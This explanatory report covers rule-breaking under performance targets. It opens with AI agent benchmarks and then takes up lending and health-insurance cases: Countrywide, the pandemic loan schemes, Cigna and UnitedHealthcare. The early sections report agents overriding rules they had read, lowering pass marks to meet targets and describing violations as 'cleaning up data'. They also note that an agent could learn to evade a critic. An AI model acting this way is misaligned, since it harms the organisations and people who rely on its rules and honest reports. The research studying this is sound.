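Of the nine model families that Li and colleagues compared in this way, only GPT and Grok showed a statistically clear change in the violation rate, and both got worse. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only 40 scenarios. Gemini's rate, for instance, could reasonably be anywhere from 30 to 57.5 percent. A buyer still can't assume that a newer model is safer under a target, or that one model's results apply to another.

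More capable models can behave better or worse than less capable ones. In one scenario, a larger model lowered the pass mark for a set of student assessments until the results met the target, while the smaller model in the same family did not. Across all the scenarios in the later tests, the larger model misbehaved where the smaller one had not in 12.5 percent of cases, and the reverse happened in 5 percent. The pattern was reversed for a pair of Qwen models, with the larger one behaving better in 16.2 percent of cases and worse in 1.2 percent.

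Each scenario had two versions. In one the agent had only a target, and in the other it was told that it had to achieve the outcome. The original tests produced 470 usable pairs of runs. Serious violations occurred in 35 percent of the runs with only a target and 42 percent of the runs with an explicit demand. Most of the misconduct therefore did not depend on an explicit demand. Some models that refused such a demand did much the same thing when they had only a target, and described it as cleaning up data or improving efficiency.

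As Li and colleagues say, these rates don't estimate how often agents will break rules in real use. The scenarios are stress tests, and an honest agent must fail many of them. Both versions include a target, so the benchmark can't show how many violations the target caused.

### Pressure to finish the task

A later benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), does compare agents with and without pressure. It simulated seven organisations, including a payments company and a regional health system, with staff directories, internal documents and work tools. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, for instance by paying a claim that the organisation was holding for a fraud review. The pressure consisted of instructions to see the task through, plus up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. Computer code, rather than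 an AI judge, identified violations by checking whether the protected item had changed.

The researchers also varied where the rule appeared. In one version it was in an internal document that the agent had to read, and in the other the user stated it directly. Averaged over 12 models, all of which are open for anyone to download, the violation rates were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
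|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Pressure increased violations in both rows, but where the rule appeared mattered more. Moving the rule from the document to the instructions cut violations under pressure by 35 points, while removing the pressure and leaving the rule in the document cut them by only 11. An insurer that puts "close the claim" in an agent's instructions and its fraud rules in a manual would be using the combination that produced the most violations in the table.

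Ignorance of the rule explains very few of these violations. Under pressure, 98.3 percent of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample the researchers examined more closely, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it, and the most common reason it gave for overriding the rule was the user's goal. About half of the violations that occurred only under pressure came before any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to produce them.

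The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50 to 66 percent of tasks, and the other six did so in 0.5 to 6.2 percent. With pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. For an organisation that can choose its model, that choice may matter more than how it words the target.

The scenarios are also harsher than most real work because the approvers were away and the agent had no tool for sending them a request, so it could only break the rule or stop. A claims department can let the agent refer the case to an employee instead. It is unclear whether that would prevent most of the violations, especially if the department counts referrals against its automation rate.

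*Beyond Goodhart's Law*, a 2026 benchmark that covers finance among other fields, checks every step an agent takes against rules drawn from regulations. Under heavy pressure, GPT-5 completed 98.2 percent of tasks but complied with the rules in only 35.2 percent. A manager who saw only the completion rate would think the system was nearly perfect and would miss the violations.

### From simulations to loans and claims

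The results on agents don't apply directly to the fixed rules and scoring formulas that many lenders and insurers use. A formula that declines applicants above a certain risk always gives the same result for the same file, whatever target the lending department has. It can't exploit a loophole by inventing a payslip or rewriting a log.

But people search for loopholes around such a system, and developers who keep the best of many scoring formulas are selecting much as the program did with its 12,500 answers, though usually from far fewer candidates. The experiments on proxies and groups of judges are relevant because they concern what happens when a program or a manager selects strongly on an imperfect measure.

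The agent experiments apply more directly where an insurer uses a language model to gather facts and recommend a decision. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) tests such a system with and without a *critic*, a second step that challenges each recommendation before a person sees it. The critic cut the share of recommendations that conflicted with underwriting guidelines from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent. The share of outputs containing made-up content, such as an alarm system not mentioned in the application, fell from 11.3 to 3.8 percent.

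This is encouraging evidence that a check can catch ordinary mistakes. It is weaker evidence about a system under pressure, since the agent in the comparison was not rewarded for speed or trained to satisfy the critic. An agent trained to satisfy the critic could learn what the critic overlooks. An agent and a critic built on the same language model might also share mistakes from the start.

A stricter design enforces the most important rules outside the language model. The prototype in *Governing the Edge* (2026) runs each commercial insurance application through ten fixed rules. Some are hard stops, which send the case to a human underwriter regardless of the system's confidence. The agent can't override a hard stop to finish a case, as it might with a rule in a manual. However, the hard stops rely on details taken from the application itself, such as a driver's record of violations, rather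 than on an independent lookup. An application could therefore get past a hard stop if the broker left out the violations or the agent copied the record incorrectly.

Checking each decision separately can also miss a problem that appears only in the total. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulate a company in which five service agents, with roles such as billing and customer retention, can each compensate a customer up to their own limit. The company also caps the total for each customer. For example, if each agent may pay $50 and the cap is $120, three agents who each pay $50 stay within their own limits but together exceed the cap by $30. An auditor who samples payments one at a time and checks each against the agent's limit would find no defect, so the company also has to audit each customer's total.

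## Case records in lending: Countrywide and the pandemic loan schemes

In August 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide introduced a faster way of approving home loans, the High Speed Swim Lane, which employees called "the Hustle" after its initials, HSSL. It ran for about nine months in Full Spectrum Lending, a division that had lent to people with weak credit until the market for such loans collapsed that year. The division then had to make safer loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

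The Hustle is unusually well documented because a former employee, Edward O'Donnell, sued and the US government took up the case. After a month-long trial in 2013, a jury found that Countrywide, its successor Bank of America and the division's chief operating officer, Rebecca Mairone, had committed fraud. An appeals court reversed that result in 2016 on legal grounds that had little to do with the quality of the loans.

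The trial evidence is still useful, but every detailed account of it favours one side. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, summarised it in *Memorandum Order* (Rakoff, 2015) to decide whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, which required him to read the evidence in the government's favour. The two sides' appeal briefs are openly partisan.

### The missing underwriter

Before the Hustle, the division's loans went through a program called CLUES, which Countrywide had used since 1993. *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015), filed for the government, describes the steps. A loan processor typed in the borrower's details. If the credit risk looked acceptable, CLUES returned an "Accept", subject to conditions. An underwriter then checked the processor's entries, decided whether the borrower had met the conditions and, if so, cleared the loan to close.

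Under the Hustle, when CLUES rated a loan Accept, the file stayed with the processor, who validated their own data entry, cleared the conditions and approved the loan. CLUES did the same job as before, and the automation rate stayed at zero because a person still signed off each loan. But CLUES could assess only the figures it received, and no second person now checked them.

Suppose a borrower says he earns $9,000 a month, and the processor enters that figure. CLUES can calculate whether $9,000 covers the payments, but a person has to judge whether someone in his job is likely to earn that much. This judgement is one of the few safeguards left on *stated-income* loans, which lack documents proving the borrower's income. According to Bharara and colleagues, the division assigned it to clerks who had not completed basic underwriter training. The division later trained them to review files,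 but relaxed the requirements because too few could pass.

### Thirty loans a month

From August 1, 2007, the division paid bonuses for the number of loans funded and for short *turn time*, the time taken to process a loan. Each loan specialist had a goal of 30 funded loans a month. A month has about 168 working hours, which allows more than five hours per funded loan, minus the time spent on applications that weren't funded. The goal alone doesn't prove that staff lacked time to check loans. The lack of training and the loss of any financial reason to be careful may have mattered more.

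Managers urged staff to move loans at "lightning speed", ran competitions and tracked processing times closely. In *Bad Hustle*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Brandon Garrett quotes a former vice president's testimony that specialists "couldn't leave for the night" if they missed their goals.

Countrywide had some warning of the likely result. Mairone had earlier led a group that set quotas for loan processors and let them clear loans without an underwriter. Employees complained that the pressure drove some processors to clear conditions fraudulently. Bharara and colleagues say the Hustle had a similar design and used many of the same processors and managers.

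The division had previously paired its measures. Processors who scored poorly on the Quality of Grade measure lost pay, but Mairone suspended this penalty for the Hustle. When O'Donnell forwarded employees' concerns that the company would now "just fund everything and worry about it later", Mairone replied, "sounds like it may work". The penalty was due to return in early 2008, but internal emails from that period indicated that nobody was calculating the scores.

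### What the quality checks found

Countrywide checked the loans twice. Reviewers in the division examined them before funding, in a process called quality assurance. After funding, an independent corporate department audited them, which the company called quality control. The trial and the appeal produced several further figures:

| Who examined the loans | Finding |
|---|---|
| Division's reviewers, during the pilot | 41% "high risk" |
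| Division's reviewers, autumn 2007 | Over 80% "high risk" |
| Corporate auditors, early 2008, first results | About 30% "severely unsatisfactory" |
| Corporate auditors, final results | 4.4% to 9.8% materially defective |
| Government's trial experts | 42.8% materially defective |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, loans from all lenders | 18% to 25% materially defective |

These figures measure different things. A "high risk" rating meant that a loan had serious problems that could make it ineligible for sale if nobody fixed them. "Severely unsatisfactory" meant that the auditors judged the loan ineligible. The 30 percent figure also included some of the division's loans from outside the Hustle.

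The early ratings arrived while the division could still fix the files, but Rakoff cites evidence that staff corrected only 5 percent of the errors behind the high-risk ratings before funding. If 800 of every 1,000 loans were high risk and each had one error, the division would have corrected 40 and funded the other 760 with the error uncorrected. Many of those errors may have been harmless, but the division couldn't know that without checking them.

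Managers also had the 41 percent figure before they expanded the programme. According to Bharara and colleagues, the pilot tested only funding and turn time, and it succeeded on both. The division then extended the Hustle to more loans, including riskier types such as stated-income loans.

### How the quality figures lost their force

In November 2007 the division was behind on its sales volume, and its president, Greg Lumsden, told colleagues to "eliminate distractions". When the chief credit officer said he had asked the quality teams to work on corrections, Lumsden replied that the division would not need to worry about quality reports if it missed its budgeted volume.

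On November 29, with approval from both men, Mairone changed the quality system so that reports went only to her, loan specialists no longer heard about their own errors, and reviewers stopped visiting to coach them. The division also dropped the mandatory checklists that guided specialists through underwriting tasks and extended the suspension of the pay penalty. It lowered base pay, which made staff more dependent on their bonuses.

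In March 2008 Lumsden complained that the division was not fighting the "severely unsatisfactory" findings hard enough. The division then introduced two schemes, the Sprint Incentive and the Poker Run, which rewarded employees for getting the auditors to overturn those findings. Quality again affected some employees' pay, but through rewards for contesting the defect rate after the loans had closed. An employee could earn the reward by finding a missing document that proved the auditor wrong, or by persuading the auditor to accept a bad loan.

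That makes the final audit figures harder to trust than the early ones. Like the unrewarded quality score in the ten-unit example, the pre-funding ratings affected nobody's pay, so nobody in the division had much reason to improve them artificially.

Countrywide therefore measured quality but gave it no weight. The division had removed the pairing before the worst figures appeared, so this was not a failure of paired measures. It does show how easily managers can remove a pairing, since they only had to suspend a penalty and shorten a mailing list, without abolishing any audits.

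### The defence's figures

Bank of America's lawyers disputed nearly all of the quality evidence. Strassberg, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants*, argue that the definitive measure was the corporate auditors' final results, which put the defect rate at 4.4 to 9.8 percent while the Hustle was running. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's reviews found material defects in 18 to 25 percent of the loans they bought across the industry, so on this view Countrywide's loans were better than usual. They say the 30 percent was a preliminary finding for a small subset, and that the final figure for that quarter was 9.8 percent.

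They also defend the process for contesting audit findings. The division's employees could dispute a finding, but the auditors made the decision, worked in a separate department and received no bonus for changing a rating. This is a fair point, and the bonus schemes give a reason to doubt the final figures but don't prove that anyone manipulated them. The drop from 30 to 9.8 percent also doesn't measure the share of findings that employees overturned, because the two figures cover different sets of loans.

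The government's 42.8 percent defect rate is also an unreliable measure of the Hustle loans. Its experts sampled a pool of 28,882 loans, of which about 11,000 came from field branches that, according to the defence, did not use the Hustle. Rakoff excluded 11,057 of these when he calculated the penalty. A 42.8 percent defect rate across the whole pool would mean about 12,360 defective loans. The rate among the remaining 17,825 loans would then be about 7 percent if every excluded loan was defective and 69 percent if none was. Both extremes are unlikely, but the pooled figure doesn't show where between them the rate for the Hustle loans fell.

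The most serious objection is that Hustle may not have caused the loan defects. The government's statistician, Charles Cowan, told Judge Rakoff, without the jury present, that he had stopped a review of the loans because it hadn't found a difference between Hustle and other loans. He added that finishing it would only have shown a higher defect rate among the others. Rakoff did not let the defence present this comparison to the jury. In its brief, the government answers that selling other bad loans is no defence to fraud, and describes the excluded evidence as showing loans of "equally poor quality".

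That may be a good legal answer, but it leaves the effect of the Hustle uncertain. If loans that went through the ordinary process were just as bad, removing the underwriters may have done less harm than the high-risk ratings suggest. The main evidence that it did harm comes from inside the company. An internal review identified the programme's practices as the "root cause" of falling loan quality, and one employee testified that the old process had produced good loans. The division's first audit results for early 2008 were also more than twice as bad as those of other Countrywide divisions. But the division had only recently moved out of subprime lending, so it might have done worse than the others anyway.

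The trial record is strong evidence that managers disregarded their own quality measures while rewarding volume, but much weaker evidence of how many bad loans the extra speed caused.

### A $1.27 billion penalty and its reversal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid about $5.02 billion for the whole pool. Without the field-branch loans, the total was $2.96 billion. Rakoff applied the experts' defect rate of 42.81 percent to that amount to set a penalty of $1.27 billion. He also ordered Mairone to pay $1 million. A Bank of America spokesman said the figure bore "no relation" to a limited Countrywide programme, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Bank of America’s Countrywide ordered to pay $1.3 billion* (2014).

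The penalty was much larger than the losses, which the government's economist put at $864 million for the whole pool, based on the balance unpaid when borrowers defaulted. The defence argued that even this figure included losses caused by the mortgage crisis, and that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could recover money by selling the houses. Default rates are a poor guide to underwriting quality in such a period, because carefully underwritten loans also failed when house prices fell.

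According to the docket on PacerMonitor (2016), the appeals court reversed the judgment on May 23, 2016, and ordered the lower court to decide in the defendants' favour. Davis Polk's *Second Circuit Reverses $1.3 Billion Penalty* (2016) explains that deliberately breaking a contractual promise is a breach of contract, but is fraud only if the party never meant to keep the promise when making it. Countrywide had promised in its contracts that the loans would be of investment quality. The government offered no proof that Countrywide intended to break that promise when it signed the contracts, and it identified no later false statement outside them.

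Garrett thinks the court misread the contracts. He argues that each sale of loans was a new deal, with a promise about their quality "as of" the date of transfer, and that Countrywide committed fraud by making those promises while knowing that many of the loans fell short. The court disagreed, so the defendants have no fraud judgment against them, but it did not find that the loans were good or that managers had heeded the audits.

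### The Paycheck Protection Program

Countrywide could have lost money on its bad loans, because its contracts allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to require it to buy them back. In the pandemic, the US government removed most of that risk for lenders. The Paycheck Protection Program, which opened in April 2020, provided about $800 billion in loans to small businesses and forgave the loans if the owners spent the money mainly on wages. Private lenders handled the applications and earned a fee for each loan. They could rely on applicants' own certifications, and the government guaranteed the loans in full.

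A lender in this position earns more by approving more loans and loses little if a borrower is an impostor. Its default rate is also almost useless for judging its decisions, since the government is expected to pay off good and bad loans alike.

Many applications came through *fintechs*, technology companies that lend or process loans online. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis investigated several of them for its report *We Are Not the Fraud Police* (2022). It found that Blueacorn, which screened applications for lenders, gave its reviewers little training and pressed them to push applications through. Blueacorn took in more than $1 billion in fees and spent less than 1 percent of that on preventing fraud.

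The best statistical evidence comes from Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan's *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023). They searched public loan records for warning signs, including businesses that had never registered, several businesses at one home address, and implausibly high pay per employee. They also compared the number of jobs each business claimed with the number it had reported to another government programme. An early version of the study, from 2021, flagged about 1.8 million loans worth some $76 billion, out of 11.8 million loans in total.

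A warning sign isn't proof of fraud, since some honest sole traders never register and two businesses can share a house. But the different signs tended to appear at the same lenders, which would be unlikely if they reflected only clerical errors. The suspicious loans were concentrated in certain fintechs, so online processing alone doesn't explain the problem. The government forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as others, so a lender's forgiveness rate would have been useless as a measure of loan quality.

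The case of Kabbage, another online lender, is closer to Countrywide's. In 2024 the bankrupt company agreed to a settlement of up to $120 million with the Justice Department over its pandemic lending. The department alleged that Kabbage had dropped underwriting steps it used before the pandemic, relied on automated tools that were poor at spotting fraud, assigned too few people to fraud reviews and discouraged them from asking borrowers for proof. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on these allegations.

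Criminal cases have mostly concerned deliberate dishonesty. In 2025 a federal jury in Texas convicted Stephanie Hockridge, a co-founder of Blueacorn, of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. Prosecutors said she and others fabricated documents for borrowers and took a share of the money. The case is evidence that a loan scheme with weak checks attracts fraud, but it doesn't show that honest reviewers make more mistakes when they hurry.

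### Bounce Back Loans

Britain's version opened in May 2020. A small business could borrow between £2,000 and £50,000, up to a quarter of its turnover, and the government guaranteed the whole loan. Applicants certified their own eligibility, and the government told lenders not to check whether applicants could afford the repayments. The government aimed to get money to businesses within a day or two. Lenders made about 1.5 million loans, worth £47 billion.

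British lenders earned interest at a fixed 2.5 percent instead of an American-style fee for each approval. They too had little to lose from a bad loan, so their incentive to check applications was weak even without a fee that rewarded speed. Bad loans also took longer than usual to show up, because borrowers owed no repayments in the first year.

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, reported in *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) that officials thought 35 to 60 percent of borrowers might fail to repay, costing £15 billion to £26 billion. *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme: an update* (2021) gave government estimates that 37 percent of the money, or £17 billion, would not be repaid and that 11 percent of loans, worth £4.9 billion, were fraudulent. These estimates were made with little repayment history, and most of the expected loss was from businesses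 unable to pay, not from fraud.

The auditors concluded that the government had put payment speed ahead of almost every other aspect of value for money. Unlike Countrywide's managers, ministers did this openly. When civil servants warned of the risks, ministers formally directed them to go ahead.

### Is it right to accept errors in an emergency?

There is a good case for putting speed ahead of fraud checks in pandemic lending. A restaurant closed by law still owes rent, and a loan is useless if it arrives after the restaurant has failed. Suppose 100 businesses each ask for £30,000, and ten of the applications are fraudulent. A two-week check would catch all ten and save £300,000, but five of the 90 honest businesses would fail while they waited. Skipping the check is better if each failure costs society more than £60,000, which it easily could when lost jobs are counted. Judging the scheme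 by its fraud rate alone would favour the check even then.

This argument applies only to checks that take time. If software can instantly compare each application with a list of existing loans and catch four of the ten frauds, skipping that check loses £120,000 and saves no honest business. Britain lacked such a check at first. Lenders began screening for duplicate applications about a month after the launch, when they had already made 61 percent of the loans by value. Building the check beforehand would have delayed the launch by a few days, but those loans would have been screened too.

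Software could also have checked in seconds for several of the warning signs that Griffin and colleagues used, such as an unregistered business or many applicants at one address.

In the emergency of spring 2020, neither government had much time to design its scheme, so an unusually high error rate was probably acceptable. A year later the American programme was still making loans, and lenders had had months to improve their checks. Yet Griffin and colleagues found that fintechs' rate of suspicious lending in 2021 was four times what it had been at the start.

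## Case records in health insurance: Cigna and UnitedHealthcare

When lenders hurry, their mistakes are mostly loans they should have refused. Health insurers have a reason to make the opposite mistake, because refusing a claim saves them money. A run of quick refusals can therefore come from pressure for speed, a wish to save money, or both. Pairing a speed target with a quality measure might correct an insurer that rushes its reviews to meet the target, but an insurer that wants the refusals has little reason to act on the quality measure.

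### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system that the American insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's system uses a list of the diagnoses for which the company will pay for each test or procedure. When a bill arrives after treatment, software checks it against the list. If the procedure and diagnosis don't match, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

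The case counts and the 1.2-second average come from Cigna's documents. Former staff, including Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system, said that doctors read nothing, and the average makes their account plausible. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that nobody loses care because the review comes after treatment. The number of claims PxDx approved is unclear, so the 300,000 refusals could be a small or large share of the total.

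The speed of the refusals doesn't show how many were wrong. Muney said the list picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and software can apply a sound rule in far less than a second. But a rule that uses only billing codes leaves out the rest of the file, and signing refusals in batches removed the step at which a doctor might have noticed a problem.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. Such a record would almost certainly have required a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. His case shows that the system could make a clear mistake and that a first appeal could fail to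 correct it, but it does not show how often either happened.

### What PxDx saved

Former executives told ProPublica that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars. Small claims were cheaper to pay. If, for example, the review costs $300, refusing a $350 test saves the insurer only $50, but a refusal that takes a doctor about a second saves nearly the whole $350. Muney said PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

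A 2014 Cigna presentation is better evidence of the motive than anyone's recollection. It concerned a test for nerve damage that costs a few hundred dollars and that Cigna was covering without reviewing any claims. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although officials had acknowledged in the presentation that patients would have "a negative customer experience" and might pay more themselves.

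Cigna's explanation that PxDx sped up payment may be true of other procedures on the list, but Cigna was already paying for this test without reviewing the claims, so PxDx could hardly have made payment any quicker. Instead, PxDx saved Cigna money by making decisions fast enough that refusing small claims was worthwhile.

Cigna also estimated, in one document, that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 17,800 refusals would produce 890 appeals, and 95 percent of the refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Appeals would therefore put very little pressure on Cigna to correct the list.

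### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna's doctors also reviewed requests for expensive treatment one at a time, and here the company did set a speed target. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined a spreadsheet from January and February 2022 that one manager called the "productivity dashboard". Cigna shared it with more than 70 doctors, who could compare their figures with their colleagues'. The spreadsheet listed a handle time for each kind of case: four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision.

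Each doctor also had a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters tried a formula:

score = number of cases × handle time per case ÷ time worked

The formula gave the exact score for 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Under this formula, a doctor who handles only prior authorizations and spends 12 minutes on each scores 33 percent. To reach 70 percent, she has to average 5.7 minutes.

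In October 2020, Debby Day, a doctor who had worked at Cigna since 2005, was on an improvement plan. It required her to score 70 percent, slightly below the median for her colleagues, or risk losing her job. The formula comes from the 2022 spreadsheets, so the calculation in 2020 may have been a little different. Day took part-time leave in 2021 and retired in 2022.

Cigna disputes much of her account and called her a "disgruntled former employee". The evidence on the main points is uneven:

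| Point in dispute | Internal documents | Former doctors | Cigna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute figure | Gives it as "handle time" | A maximum | An average |
| Effect on pay | 2019 email counts case volume toward raises, bonuses and stock | Speed mattered more than accuracy | Pay doesn't depend on refusals or handle time |
| Quickest decision | No evidence reported | Refusal | Approval |

The email and Cigna's statement about pay could both be literally true, because the email is about case volume and the statement is about refusals and handle time. But a doctor with fixed hours who decides more cases spends less time on each.

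Cigna also said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but wouldn't say what was wrong with it. It said it did not use the dashboard to evaluate doctors, but then added that managers might discuss the score with a doctor who was far from her peers. Day's improvement plan went well beyond a discussion. Cigna has since said that the dashboard caused "inadvertent confusion" and that the company was reassessing its use.

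Day complained that these figures ignored whether decisions were right. She said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. In a call she recorded, her supervisor said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but "we need to get your productivity up". A doctor whose job depended on this score had a speed target with no quality measure to balance it, though Cigna may have measured quality elsewhere and says it judges productivity by more than one spreadsheet.

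### Why a refusal might be the quickest decision

Day says the way Cigna divided the work favoured refusals, which a speed target alone does not do. Nurses could approve requests themselves, so the doctors got the ones that a nurse had recommended refusing or was unsure about. Nurses drafted the wording for the refusals they recommended, and a doctor who agreed could paste it in and move on. Day and another former medical director said colleagues called this "click and close". A doctor who suspected a mistake had to read the records and check the guidelines before deciding.

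Cigna said it had never heard the phrase and would not tolerate the practice. It also argued that approving everything would be far quicker, because a refusal requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and sometimes a call to the patient's doctor. That is plausible when the reviewer does the whole review. But if a nurse has already done most of the work, the quickest decision is whichever one she recommended. Cigna could settle this by comparing how long its doctors spent accepting recommended refusals with how long they spent overruling them.

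Day gave examples of errors she found by reading slowly. A nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip. These are her recollections, though a colleague's email also complained of "messes" in reports from the company's overseas nurses. No published figures show whether doctors with higher scores wrongly refused more requests.

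On this evidence, the dashboard was a real speed target, and Day's account doesn't depend on any order to refuse more claims. But the motive to review faster is hard to separate completely from the motive to refuse more. Faster review saves on salaries, and when a hurried doctor accepts a wrong refusal, Cigna also saves the cost of the treatment, so the company had less reason to notice the mistake than if the mistake had lost it money.

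Careful review can save money too. In her early years at Cigna, Day noticed doctors prescribing a costly immune treatment to patients who had no medical need for it. She wrote a policy on when Cigna should cover it, which she said saved millions of dollars and earned her bonuses and stock.

### UnitedHealthcare's two tests

Older patients leaving hospital after a fall or a stroke often need *post-acute care*. This can mean a stay in a skilled nursing facility, an inpatient rehabilitation facility for more intensive therapy or, for the most seriously ill, a long-term acute care hospital. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examines how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, handled requests for these stays. The subcommittee's majority staff based the report on more than 280,000 pages of company documents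 but sometimes drew stronger conclusions than the documents support.

In spring 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered two tools. One, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed the reviewer to the relevant evidence in a patient's records. Internal testing found that it saved six to ten minutes per review. The committee approved it after hearing that a doctor or nurse would still have to verify the evidence.

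The other tool, the HCE Auto Authorization Model, sorted requests into those that software could approve and those that staff had to review. It took into account how often UnitedHealthcare refused the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much money automatic approval would save over paying reviewers. According to the minutes, early tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more refusals. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

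The minutes attribute the extra refusals to evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model made review both faster and more accurate, but a tool that is good at finding reasons to refuse will also produce more refusals whether or not it is equally good at finding reasons to approve. Independent doctors could have reread the requests on which the old and new reviews disagreed, without knowing which review had reached which decision. The passages of the minutes that the subcommittee's staff quote mention no such check. UnitedHealthcare measured speed and the refusal rate, but a refusal rate does not measure quality, because either a rise or a fall can be an improvement.

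### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-acute care rose steeply over this period:

| Share of requests that UnitedHealthcare refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
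| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

These refusals rose from about 22,000 in 2019 to about 74,500 in 2022. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the overall rate did not reveal the change.

The subcommittee's staff stress that refusals rose while the company was introducing automation, but the timing fits only partly. The refusal rate for skilled nursing nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, before the committee considered either tool. The larger increases came in 2021 and 2022, but the minutes don't link either tool specifically to post-acute care.

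In 2021 UnitedHealthcare also began moving its post-acute requests to naviHealth, which its parent, UnitedHealth Group, had bought through its subsidiary Optum in 2020. The rise in skilled nursing refusals continued through 2022, naviHealth's first full year handling the requests. But Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, and its refusal rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 (6.3 percent) than in 2019 (7.1 percent). CVS refused 18 to 20 percent throughout, more than UnitedHealthcare did even in 2022. A contract with naviHealth therefore doesn't always bring a sharp rise in refusals, although it isn't clear how many of Humana's requests naviHealth handled.

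UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before. The company attributed the increase to new prior authorization requirements for home care, Medicare's change from a 60-day to a 30-day billing period, and patients' growing preference for care at home. The increase could also mean that the company was sending patients home instead of to nursing facilities, but the data don't show how many of the home care patients had first asked for a nursing facility.

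### Minutes saved and stays refused

A rough calculation suggests that the six to ten minutes saved on a review were worth little compared with a refused stay. In 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, but at these rates an insurer saves about $12,700 when it refuses a stay and pays for a month of home care instead. Assuming a reviewer costs $60 an hour, shortening a review by six to ten minutes saves $6 to $10. Refusing one stay therefore saves as much as shortening about 1,300 to 2,100 reviews.

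So even if UnitedHealthcare bought these tools purely to save time, they would probably affect its finances mainly through any change in the number of refusals. That gives the company a motive to refuse more claims, but doesn't prove that it acted on it. The minutes show that committee members also worried about what reviewers' time would cost if manual reviews increased.

The evidence about CVS is more direct, because its managers had to choose between faster decisions and the savings from refusals, and they chose the savings. When CVS tested a model meant to "Maximize Approvals", it found that the model approved too many hospital and other inpatient admissions that the company thought it should refuse. By March 2022 CVS had also shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Either change would have given many patients a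 faster answer.

### naviHealth's predicted lengths of stay

naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. In one case from 2019, before UnitedHealth Group owned naviHealth, it estimated that a patient in a skilled nursing facility would need 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

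According to the subcommittee staff's summary, the news organisation STAT reported that UnitedHealthcare pursued savings by giving reviewers performance goals that included keeping strictly to the algorithm's recommendations. STAT's reporting relied partly on former employees, and the staff note that such informal pressure is unlikely to appear in official documents.

If the reporting is right, the goal measured neither speed nor quality. An average can be accurate for a group and wrong for nearly everyone in it. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 12 days in a facility and half need 21. The average is 16.5 days, and a reviewer who ends payment on day 17 does so too early for half of them. The goal would also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, because patients often leave when payment stops, and the records would then show many stays of about 17 days.

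UnitedHealthcare says nH Predict did not decide whether patients could enter a facility. A January 2022 presentation describes staff completing nH Predict to determine a patient's "optimal" placement. The company told the subcommittee that the presentation is wrong if it means the algorithm made admission decisions.

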